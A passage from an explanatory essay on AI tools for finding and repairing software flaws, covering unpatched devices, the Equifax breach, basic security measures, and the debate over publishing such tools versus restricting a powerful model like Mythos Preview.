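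Some devices never get updates. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the maker has stopped maintaining the product. Sharing the tools publicly can even make such devices less safe, because each fix to a current open-source library may reveal a flaw in the old copy inside an abandoned device. The owner has to replace the device or cut it off from the network.

Defenders can also miss a forgotten copy of the software when they repair a flaw. Murphy and Stone describe how the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for web applications, in March 2017. Its staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it in May, stayed unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. A better tool for finding or repairing flaws in Struts would not have helped, because Equifax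 lacked an accurate list of its own software.

Verizon's figure of 31% implies that about 69% of breaches begin with something other than a software flaw, such as a stolen password or a deceived employee. In the UK survey, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. For a small organization, improving these basics may prevent more attacks than running a CRS.

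### Publishing or restricting

Supporters of publishing the tools say it lets more defenders use them. The finalists' systems are free and can run on a limited budget, so infrastructure operators that can't qualify for or afford a private program could use them. Supporters also doubt that secrecy would hold attackers back for long. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the abilities Anthropic announced with Mythos Preview belonged to a world the finalists had "been living in for a while now".

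Supporters of restricted release want defenders to have a head start. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public and gave it first to organizations whose software many others depend on, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, warned that AI tools for finding flaws create "a potential advantage for attackers if they get access to the same data".

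The two sides are partly talking about different things. The finalists published the software around the models, and that software can do little without a capable model. In several tests, general coding agents outperformed the contest's systems, so withholding those systems would probably do little to hinder attackers. For the same reason, publishing them helps defenders less than it would if there were no good alternatives. Publishing the repair tools and checks is easiest to justify because attackers gain least from them.

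People who publish offensive AI tools often argue that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. That is a poor long-term defense if users can replace the model, because a harmless prototype may become dangerous with a more capable model, and nobody can recall the copies already published.

There is a stronger case for restricting a powerful model, and Mosk's results suggest that the companies with access used their head start well. But the restriction also opened a gap between them and companies without access. Outside researchers may have narrowed that gap a little. After the launch, those who had specialized in the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. An earlier trend may account for part of the drop in the Glasswing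 companies' code.

A head start helps defenders only if they can repair their systems before it ends. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, a large software company may have time to find and fix many flaws and distribute the repairs before attackers can download a comparable model. But a hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch would still be unprotected about nine months after attackers could download that model.
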